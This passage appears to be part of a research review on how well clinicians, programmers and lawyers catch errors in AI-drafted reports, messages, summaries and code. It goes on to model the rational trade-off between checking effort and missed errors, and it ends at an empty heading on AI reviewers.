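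The readers left about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 with the template. Assuming the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more. One reader's mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. With only three readers, one person's habits can change the result. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them had co-founded.

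The pilot's numbers show that at most eight clinically significant seeded errors got past the readers. About 15 of the 30 drafts had one to three seeded errors each, so the readers faced roughly 15 to 45 in total. The readers caught at least 80% of the clinically significant errors if there were 40 of them, but could have missed most of them if there were only ten.

The software may also have made invented findings easier to catch than omitted ones. It highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or not, so it would draw a reader's attention to an invented effusion but not to a nodule that the draft left out.

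### More findings, and more similar readers

Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues (2025) used drafts that a model generated directly from the images. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays without drafts and then again with them. Their average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Two experienced chest radiologists rated the reports, and the median quality score was 4.5 out of 5 with or without drafts, although fewer reports scored low when the radiologists had drafts.

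The researchers also checked the findings in 258 of the X-rays. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* gives the radiologists' sensitivity for four kinds of abnormality:

| Abnormality | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (a hazy or white area) | 28.8% | 51.3% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 56.8% | 74.7% |
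| Pleural lesions | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) | 84.3% | 90.8% |

The unaided session always came first, so the radiologists had already seen every X-ray when they received the drafts. Part of the gain in speed and sensitivity could come from this second look. A second look seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than 22 points for lung opacity, but it might explain some of the smaller gains. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a design that avoids this problem, in which three radiologists read 50 X-rays with and without help and either reading was equally likely to come first.

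The drafts also made Hong's readers perform more alike. Without drafts, their overall sensitivity ranged from 54.2% to 80.7%. With drafts, the lowest score rose to 71.1%, while the highest hardly changed, at 80.8%. The range for specificity narrowed from 84.9–93.4% to 85.2–87.3%.

The reader whose specificity had been 93.4% must therefore have lost at least six points, so this person's false positive rate rose from 6.6% to at least 12.7%. The reader may have begun to accept false findings from the drafts (errors of commission), or the drafts may have made the reader more willing to report any faint abnormality, including real ones.

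For one X-ray, the radiologists' reports became more alike when they had an AI draft. Without it, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule. The draft instead described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications" (small calcified scars, usually harmless). In the second session, with the draft, four radiologists used its term and only one still mentioned a nodule. The draft may have been right, since a calcified scar can look like a nodule, but if it was wrong, four radiologists repeated its mistake.

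It is unclear whether AI drafts made radiologists miss more nodules in general. Diagnostic Imaging gives a sensitivity of 86.7% for unaided radiologists and 80% with AI, but it attributes the 80% to "AI-enhanced reporting" in one place and to the software in another. If the 80% is for radiologists working from the drafts, the drafts led them to leave out nodules they would otherwise have reported. But it may be for the software alone, which would show that the drafts often omitted nodules but not whether the radiologists added them.

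Hong's team included researchers from Soombit.ai, the company whose model the team tested. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, notes that the corresponding author disclosed employment with the developer.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective trial, found a similar narrowing among junior radiologists. Two of them read each patient's images, one with an AI draft and one without, so neither group had easier patients. Reports that began as drafts had higher average quality scores, and those scores varied less (standard deviation 0.50 against 0.80). Assessors also agreed slightly more with their findings (4.30 against 4.14). Like Hong's study, the trial assessed the reports, not whether the radiologists caught errors in the drafts.

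### Live practice and the trouble with addenda

Radiologists in an experiment know that their answers will be scored, which may make them more careful. Huang and colleagues instead studied radiologists doing their ordinary work in a 12-hospital system. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from AI drafts with the same number that those radiologists had reported just before they started using the drafts.

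The time per X-ray fell by about 29 seconds. It did not change over the same period for colleagues who did not use the drafts, so a general speed-up at the hospitals probably does not explain the drop. But Huang and colleagues did not randomise the drafts. Radiologists chose the drafting template themselves, and they may have preferred it for X-rays where the draft looked good.

Blinded assessors found no difference in accuracy between reports written with and without AI drafts, and they found omissions and extraneous content about equally often in both. However, the assessors agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.37 for chest X-rays and 0.41 for the rest on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could hide a small improvement or decline.

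Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to reports they have already signed. They found 16 among reports written without drafts (0.13%) and 17 among reports written with drafts (0.14%). They took this to suggest that the quality of interpretation had not changed.

Addenda are a poor measure of missed errors because someone has to notice an error before a radiologist can write an addendum about it. Another doctor may notice it and question the report, or a later scan may show what the radiologist overlooked. If a patient never has another scan, an unreported nodule may never lead to an addendum.

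Researchers can find some of the errors that addenda don't record by rechecking signed reports. In *Artificial intelligence assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their signed reports and found 5,289 possible discrepancies. An outside radiologist reviewed these and judged that 47 of the reports had missed something clinically relevant. That is 0.19% of all the reports, more than the share with an addendum in Huang's hospitals, even though this method could not detect anything that both the software and the original radiologist had missed.

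The counts of 16 and 17 are also too small to rule out that the true rate of addenda halved or doubled. Drafts might change which errors remain in reports, too. Other doctors are more likely to notice obvious misses than faint ones, so if drafts prevented some obvious misses but caused a larger number of faint ones, addenda could become rarer while the total number of missed findings rose.

### The First Read study

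Aidoc, a radiology software company, released results in November 2026 for First Read, which drafts reports of CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases that radiologists had read either with or without First Read. Independent specialists rated the reports without knowing which had involved First Read. They used a version of RADPEER, a scale on which one radiologist scores agreement with another's report.

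| Reports with a discrepancy likely to be clinically important | With First Read | Without First Read | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | 2.4% | 4.4% | −45% |
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 4.8% | −31% |

If the drafts caused the whole difference, they prevented about 20 important discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 per 1,000 chest X-rays, which would be a substantial benefit. The specialists found important discrepancies in 4.8% of unaided chest X-ray reports, more than 30 times Huang's addendum rate of 0.13%. Even allowing for the different hospitals and definitions, the addendum rate is not a plausible estimate of how often radiologists miss something.

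How much of the difference in errors is due to the drafts depends on why some cases were read with First Read and others without it. If hospitals tried it first on simpler scans, or if more experienced radiologists were more willing to use it, reports written with it would have had fewer errors anyway. Blinding the specialists does not remove these differences. The results also come from the company that makes First Read.

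The specialists were also checking finished reports. Unless they interpreted each scan before reading its report, as the auditors of British emergency CT scans had to, they may have missed some of the same findings the reports missed. This would lower the discrepancy rate in both groups, but it would favour First Read only if errors from AI drafts were harder to spot than radiologists' own errors, which is possible when the draft reads smoothly.

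First Read does not yet have clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Aidoc still calls it investigational. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the FDA granted it that designation for chest X-rays in June 2026. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in its review, but not permission to sell the device. Aidoc points out that First Read shares its architecture with the company's FDA-cleared software for triaging abdominal CT scans. Triage software ranks scans by how soon a radiologist should read them, so a finding it misses may delay a reading, but an omission in a draft can carry over into the signed report.

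### Where drafts save time

Drafts seem to save the most time on scans that look normal. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median reporting time for chest X-rays was 2 minutes without AI and 32 seconds with it. For normal X-rays, the median fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

An all-clear from AI speeds radiologists up even when the AI does not draft the report. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays in daily practice. When the AI found nothing, they took 10.8 seconds per X-ray if they could see its result and 13.1 if they could not. When the AI found an abnormality, seeing the result did not change their reading time.

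Most X-rays with an all-clear draft are normal, so spending less time on them is often sensible. But a draft that misses the only abnormality looks the same, and the radiologist will probably give it the same few seconds. In the 1991 timing experiment on satisfaction of search, readers took an average of 25 seconds to find a real lesion. They were reading film under test conditions, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a reader who signs after 12 seconds has little time to search the image.

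Radiologists may also speed up as they get used to the drafts. In a second study by Hong and colleagues, published in September 2025, five radiologists used a different model on 756 chest X-rays. Drafts cut reading times by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* adds that the share of drafts the radiologists approved without revision rose considerably during the study.

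Hong's team interprets the drop in changes as growing confidence in the drafts. The radiologists may have learned that some of their early changes were unnecessary, in which case making fewer did no harm. They may also have become less careful. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to know whether the radiologists stopped making needless changes or stopped correcting errors.

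AI drafts do not always save time. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) describes a brain MRI study in which AI assistance reduced reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but drafting the report's impression with AI increased editing time.

### Better reports from weaker checking

None of the improvements in final reports rules out the possibility that radiologists check drafts badly, because overall accuracy depends mainly on the cases where the draft is right. Hong's result for pleural lesions shows how little the total reveals. Radiologists reported 77.7% of these lesions without drafts and 87.4% with them, which is 777 and 874 out of every 1,000. Suppose the drafts had listed 900 of the 1,000 and omitted 100. The totals below are Hong's, and the breakdown is invented:

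| Pleural lesions in the final report | Without drafts | With drafts, same detection of omissions | With drafts, lower detection of omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions the draft lists (900) | 727 | 824 | 860 |
| Lesions the draft omits (100) | 50 | 50 | 14 |
| Total | 777 | 874 | 874 |

In the middle column, radiologists find half of the omitted lesions, just as they would without a draft. In the last column they find only 14, but they keep more of the lesions that the draft lists, so the total is the same. Patients as a group do equally well in both cases, and better than without drafts. But in the last column, 36 patients have lesions that are missed and that a radiologist working alone would have found.

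The last column is plausible, since readers of mammograms missed many more cancers when an AI had failed to mark them than when they read without AI. AI drafts also omit findings fairly often. In one chest X-ray study that Huang, Zhu and Ni summarise, assessors recorded missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports.

The abnormalities that drafts omit may also be hard for people to see. Huang and colleagues used their model's drafts to look for urgent, unexpected cases of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Radiologists had reported 33 such cases, and the system flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it did not flag, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, whereas the draft said there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist who was unsure about a faint line on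 the X-ray might easily accept that statement. Because the cases came from radiologists' reports, the count leaves out any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed.

False findings could follow the same pattern. A draft might help radiologists avoid several of their own false positives but add one they would never have made, such as an effusion in a patient with no fluid. The final reports would then contain fewer false findings overall, even if radiologists never caught the ones the draft added.

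Among these radiology studies, only the pilot by Acosta and colleagues combined seeded errors with a comparison group, and it did not report what share of those errors readers caught. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies of AI report writing published up to May 2026 and judged none to be at low risk of bias. Too few studies measured errors in compatible ways for them to combine any results, and studies reported omissions and false findings inconsistently.

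Researchers may not always need a new experiment to fill this gap. Hong's team has the AI drafts and the reports each radiologist wrote with and without them for the same X-rays. For the 258 X-rays where the team also checked the findings, it could count how often radiologists in each session reported the abnormalities that the drafts omitted, and how often they reported the drafts' false findings. The fixed order of the sessions would still complicate the comparison, but practice could not easily explain a fall in detection of the omitted abnormalities, since a second look should make them easier to find.

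## How many errors do reviewers catch in AI-drafted messages, summaries and code?

In several studies outside radiology, reviewers' detection rates for errors in AI drafts ranged from 8% for one defect in a programming experiment to 82% for one kind of mistake in discharge summaries, so the type of error seems to matter a great deal.

### Replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians deal with the messages patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

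In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages, edited them as they saw fit, and sent them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

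One of the four misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In the third, the AI missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth was a generic reply about stomach viruses, although the patient was a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. A parent who relied on it might have waited at home when the child needed emergency treatment. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

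Physicians did little better on the other three drafts. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 left each error in place, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error.

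In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% (15 people) judged the drafts safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply that contained one of the errors.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies without drafts, so the study shows that detection was low, but not that the drafts reduced it. This matters most for the child with ketoacidosis, because an unknown number of doctors would have missed the diagnosis even without a draft.

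Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts. The physicians also knew that no real child was at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual.

They may also have accepted more drafts unedited than they would in a clinic. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of Biro's physicians edited a draft without fixing its error.

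### Which drafts clinicians use

Clinicians can also ignore a bad draft and write their own reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,570 messages from Stanford Health Care, each with an AI draft. The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded.

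Clinicians therefore seem to avoid the worse drafts, but the effect is smaller than it looks. The discarded drafts contained 96% of the errors, but they also made up 92% of the drafts, so discarding the same number at random would have removed about 92% of the errors. Clinicians may also have discarded drafts for reasons other than errors. For example, they might prefer to answer complicated questions themselves, and AI probably makes more mistakes on those.

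Incomplete answers to the patient's question were 8 percentage points less common in the drafts that clinicians used. Replies that lacked empathy, contained another patient's data or greeted the patient by the wrong name were also less common.

A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used. These included failing to direct a patient to more urgent care (1.1 percentage points more common), failing to say what to do if symptoms got worse (0.4 points) and leaving out other possible diagnoses (0.3 points). Chen and colleagues had expected clinicians to avoid drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle ones. The pattern fits, but the evidence is weak because 1.1% of 132 drafts is only one or two drafts.

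The error counts are also rough because an AI checker produced them. When a physician labelled the errors in 100 of the drafts, the checker found 58% of the physician's errors, and only 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's. It may have missed omissions especially often, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that weakness in AI checkers of clinical notes. The checker assessed the drafts, not the replies that clinicians sent, so the counts do not show how many errors clinicians corrected or how many reached patients.

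### Discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in October 2026 that followed errors from the draft to the signed document. The AI made these errors itself, whereas Biro's team had chosen which drafts would be wrong. The researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department into two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from a standard template, while an AI drafted the other group's for doctors to check. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI-drafted documents.

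The doctors removed 18 of 22 statements (82%) that the AI had added without support in the child's record, but they caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly. The samples are small, but the difference is probably real. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would not overlap (roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%).

An AI draft can expand "MS" wrongly because the abbreviation can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Both kinds of mistake in the trial are errors of commission, so the distinction between commission and omission can't explain why doctors caught one much more often than the other. A symptom that nobody mentioned may surprise a doctor who has just treated the child, while a wrong expansion is less surprising because it uses a real medical term and corresponds to a real entry in the record.

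Doctors may have deleted some unsupported statements just to shorten the document, without realising they were false. They may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions but left them because they judged them harmless. In that case, 27% would understate their ability to recognise errors.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions uncorrected. A hospital that tracked only how often doctors edited drafts would probably conclude that they were checking carefully.

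None of these errors seems to have done serious harm. Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. However, only 58 of the records were AI-drafted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also does not show whether the drafts led reviewers to catch fewer errors.

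A South Korean study compared AI-assisted discharge notes with notes that doctors wrote by hand. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that six emergency physicians produced notes for 50 cases and that assessors scored them from 1 to 5. AI drafts edited by physicians scored 4.38 for correctness and 4.23 for completeness, while handwritten notes scored 4.20 and 4.03. But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, higher than the edited ones. The physicians may have cut some details that belonged in the note, or they may have accepted slightly less completeness in exchange for a shorter note.

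People can be much better at correcting machine-written text than the abbreviation result suggests. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, reviewers fixed about seven in eight faulty notes. Speech-recognition mistakes may be easier to notice than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's mistakes usually read well.

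### Computer code

In medicine, researchers usually see only the draft and the final version. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what reviewers did in between. Its 36 participants worked on short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code. Each task came with automated tests that the code had to pass and a brief that listed the requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

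Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task and visibly wrong in another, where the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining task, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the requirements.

Participants easily identified the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks.

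In one task, the agent's code for calculating a member's account balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the brief or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

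| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| made some check beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed the defect* | 10 | 18 |

*Includes one defect in each round that a participant fixed without a targeted check.

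Nearly everyone did some checking, but much of it could not have found the defect. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 tasks. In 29 of these, they relied on the required tests alone or added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested for a different, plausible problem. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

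In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced the evidence they needed. This differs from the chest X-ray experiments on satisfaction of search, in which radiologists often looked straight at the abnormality they missed. An X-ray image already contains the evidence, but a programmer may have to think of the right test to produce it.

Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

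Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Part of the difference must be the time spent repairing the code. Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of the task not typing (62% of the time, compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking.

Eye tracking was less useful for telling successes from failures. Overall, people made fewer fixations per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147 against 167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more per minute in the task where they fixed the defect, so differences between people probably explain the overall result. Heart and breathing measurements did not separate successes from failures either.

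Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who had used AI agents more did no better. This suggests that, for reviewers, practice at delegating work can't replace understanding it.

The improvement in the second round came from better checks, since people were about as likely to check as before. By then they had seen their first-round results, and one participant recalled thinking there might be a trap in the questions. The first-round rate of 28% is therefore probably closer to what happens when people have no reason to be suspicious. Even that rate may not match ordinary work, because the tasks were short and some participants said the tasks felt low-stakes.

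A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening correct task. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive.

Like Biro's study, the experiment had no condition without drafts, so it is unclear how often participants would have overlooked the same requirements if they had written the code themselves.

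### Do omissions require redoing the work?

The error in the refund task was an omission in the code. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that reviewers of AI-drafted legal documents cannot find missing material just by reading the draft.

Courts have mostly worried about errors of commission, especially invented citations. A database that Williams cites lists more than 2,293 incidents of this kind. Lawyers can easily check a citation by looking it up and a quotation by comparing it with its source, but they do not always do so. In one case Williams describes, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification.

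An AI draft could omit a fact or a precedent that binds the court. Every citation may be real and every quotation accurate, so checking them will not reveal the omission. To find it, the lawyer has to research the question again, which is the work the AI was supposed to do. Williams concludes that "review of the output cannot discharge the duty, even in principle". New York's model court rule requires people who file AI-assisted documents to make sure they contain no fabricated material, but a lawyer could meet that requirement and still file a brief that leaves out the controlling case.

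Biro's physicians found omissions at least as often as other errors, contrary to what Williams's account would predict. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of each. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not share AI checkers' difficulty with omissions, but warn that the comparison is only indicative.

The result is weak evidence against Williams. There were only four errors, so one unusually hard or easy draft could have hidden a difference. With 20 physicians, the results are also compatible with a gap of 20 percentage points between omissions and other errors.

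The other errors in Biro's study also differed from invented citations. Outdated vaccination advice looks the same as current advice to a physician who does not know that the guidance has changed, and the patient's message gives no clue. A physician who read the drafts quickly and looked nothing up could easily miss all four errors. If Williams is right, catch rates for errors of commission and omissions should differ mainly among reviewers who check each statement against a source, because they would find the errors of commission but still miss the omissions.

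The physicians who caught the ketoacidosis had the patient's message in front of them, and a doctor who read it and thought about the diagnosis could see that the reply was wrong. In a sense, they redid the work, as Williams says they must, but it probably took less than a minute. Finding a missing precedent could take hours and cancel out the time the draft saved.

Some omissions leave traces in the text. In clinical notes that Fox and colleagues had checked for completeness, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. If an AI leaves an examination finding out of one section but relies on it in the diagnosis, a careful reader may notice the mismatch. Williams's claim that nothing in the output points to what is absent is therefore too strong for documents that repeat facts, though it holds better for a legal brief that never mentions the missing case.

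Reviewers also have less to redo when someone has already written down what the draft should contain. A patient's question shows what a reply has to answer, which may be why incomplete answers were so much rarer among the drafts that Stanford's clinicians used. Dissanayake's participants had a list of requirements, and they fixed the missing refunds in 75% of cases. However, a list only helps if reviewers carefully compare the draft with it. All six programming tasks came with a list, but participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

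Omissions seem to be the most common error in some kinds of AI draft. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of clinical notes that AI wrote from recorded consultations, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. A doctor who checks every sentence of such a note against the recording could correct every false statement but still miss the omissions, which are most of the errors.

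## Is checking less a reasonable response to good drafts?

A reviewer who examined every draft as thoroughly as possible would catch more errors but save little time. Some errors do too little harm to justify the time it takes to find them, so a lower detection rate can be a sensible trade. Economists use the term rational inattention for limiting how much attention one gives to something because attention takes effort. A low detection rate could result from this or from bias, which makes reviewers miss errors that they would have thought worth the effort of catching.

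### Rare errors

As drafts improve, errors become rarer, and people often miss rare things. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that participants in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

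Fleck and Mitroff found much the same when people searched for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Ten participants missed 10% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 0.70% to 0.06%. These rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 3.7 in both conditions, while the criterion (c) rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. The calculation is rough because each condition had only six or seven false alarms, but *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) also reports that rarity left discrimination unchanged. Rarity made people want more evidence before calling something a target and give up sooner when they had found nothing.

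Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. According to the HealthManagement article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since the radiologists probably took more care when they knew they were in a study.

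Other medical studies have found no such effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study by Gur and colleagues that also found no significant effect on accuracy.

### How much evidence to demand

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rarer errors. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that produces the most correct decisions. It depends on d′ and on how common each kind of item is. But reviewers also care which mistakes they make, and *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* combines the theory with the costs of misses and false alarms. If p is the share of lines that are wrong, the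 cheapest criterion is:

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

The reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of 2 and, after a month of good drafts, caught 50% of errors instead of 84% and wrongly changed 2% of correct lines instead of 16%. If missing an error is nine times as bad as wrongly changing a correct line, the best criterion was 0 when 10% of lines were wrong. Once the drafts had improved and only 1.5% of lines were wrong, the best criterion was about 1, which is where the reviewer's criterion ended up.

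The reviewer may therefore have adapted correctly. In 1,000 lines with 15 errors, keeping the old criterion of 0 would mean missing two errors instead of seven or eight, but spoiling about 156 correct lines instead of 22. But if a miss were 66 times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer should have kept the old criterion.

### How long to check

The formula treats d′ as fixed, but reviewers can often raise it by looking longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long they should look, using a theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946.

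In Lijo's model, a draft contains an important error with probability q, and never more than one. If there is an error, the reviewer takes κ minutes to find it on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in the first five minutes and an 86% chance within ten, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before. Repairing an error takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs E minutes, which may be other people's time. The expected total is:

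V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + e^(−V/κ) × E]

Each extra minute of checking costs one minute and saves q × (E − R) ÷ κ × e^(−V/κ) minutes. The saving is largest at the start, when V is zero. If even the first minute saves less than it costs, the reviewer should not check at all. Checking therefore pays only when q is above a threshold, q†:

q† = κ ÷ (E − R)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until an extra minute saves exactly one minute, which happens at:

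best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

If we substitute this time into the detection formula, the share of drafts that still contain an error is q†, whatever the value of q.

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error takes up 600 minutes. The threshold is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts with an error after checking |
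|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 0.5% |

The detection rate falls from 96% to 15% between the first row and the fourth, but the share of final reports with an error stays the same. A hospital that tracked only detection would think its radiologists were getting worse when they were doing what they should. Across these four rows, better drafts save time but do not make the final reports more accurate. Accuracy improves only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

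The exact figures depend on the assumptions. Lijo found that if reviewers stop as soon as they find an error, errors escape in 0.60% of drafts when 30% of drafts are wrong and in 0.84% when 2% are wrong, so better drafts lead to slightly more escaped errors. The formulas also fail if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, and the model leaves out false alarms.

Some errors take much longer to find than others. If finding a missing precedent in a legal brief takes two hours on average, and overlooking it wastes the same ten hours, q† rises to about 20%. A lawyer who followed the model would look up the citations but not search for missing cases unless more than a fifth of drafts omitted one. Rational checking could therefore leave most errors of omission in place, although a missing precedent that loses the case would do far more harm than ten wasted hours.

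A rational choice for the reviewer may also be bad for everyone else. If an escaped error takes up ten hours and only one of them is the doctor's, the doctor's threshold for checking is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. The doctor would not check drafts that are wrong 5% of the time, so all of the errors would reach patients.

### The cost of trusting drafts too much

Even reviewers who bear all the consequences of missed errors need to know how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose 5% are wrong, but a reviewer thinks only 0.5% are and stops checking. This saves about 9 minutes per draft, but errors go uncaught in 5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, and the additional missed errors add an average of 25 minutes per draft later. The net loss is about 16 minutes per draft, though anyone timing the reviewer would see only the saving.

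Lijo also gives a general formula. If reviewers think the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still check a little, they lose this many minutes per draft:

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

When κ is 5 minutes, underestimating the error rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per draft, while overestimating it tenfold loses only 7. A reviewer who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards a higher estimate.

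Drafts do not come with a known error rate, so someone has to measure it. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q†, a hospital needs enough consecutive clean audits (k) that a drafter at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − q†)^k ≤ 0.05

For a threshold of 0.85%, k is 352. Even a good drafter could easily fail this test. One that was wrong in 0.4% of drafts, less than half the threshold, would have only about a one-in-four chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row.

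Ordinary reviews are a poor substitute for these audits. When 1% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who follows the model finds only 15% of the errors, so they could review hundreds of drafts without making a correction. A reviewer who took the lack of corrections as proof that the drafts were good would check even less and find even fewer errors.

### A test on AI reviewers

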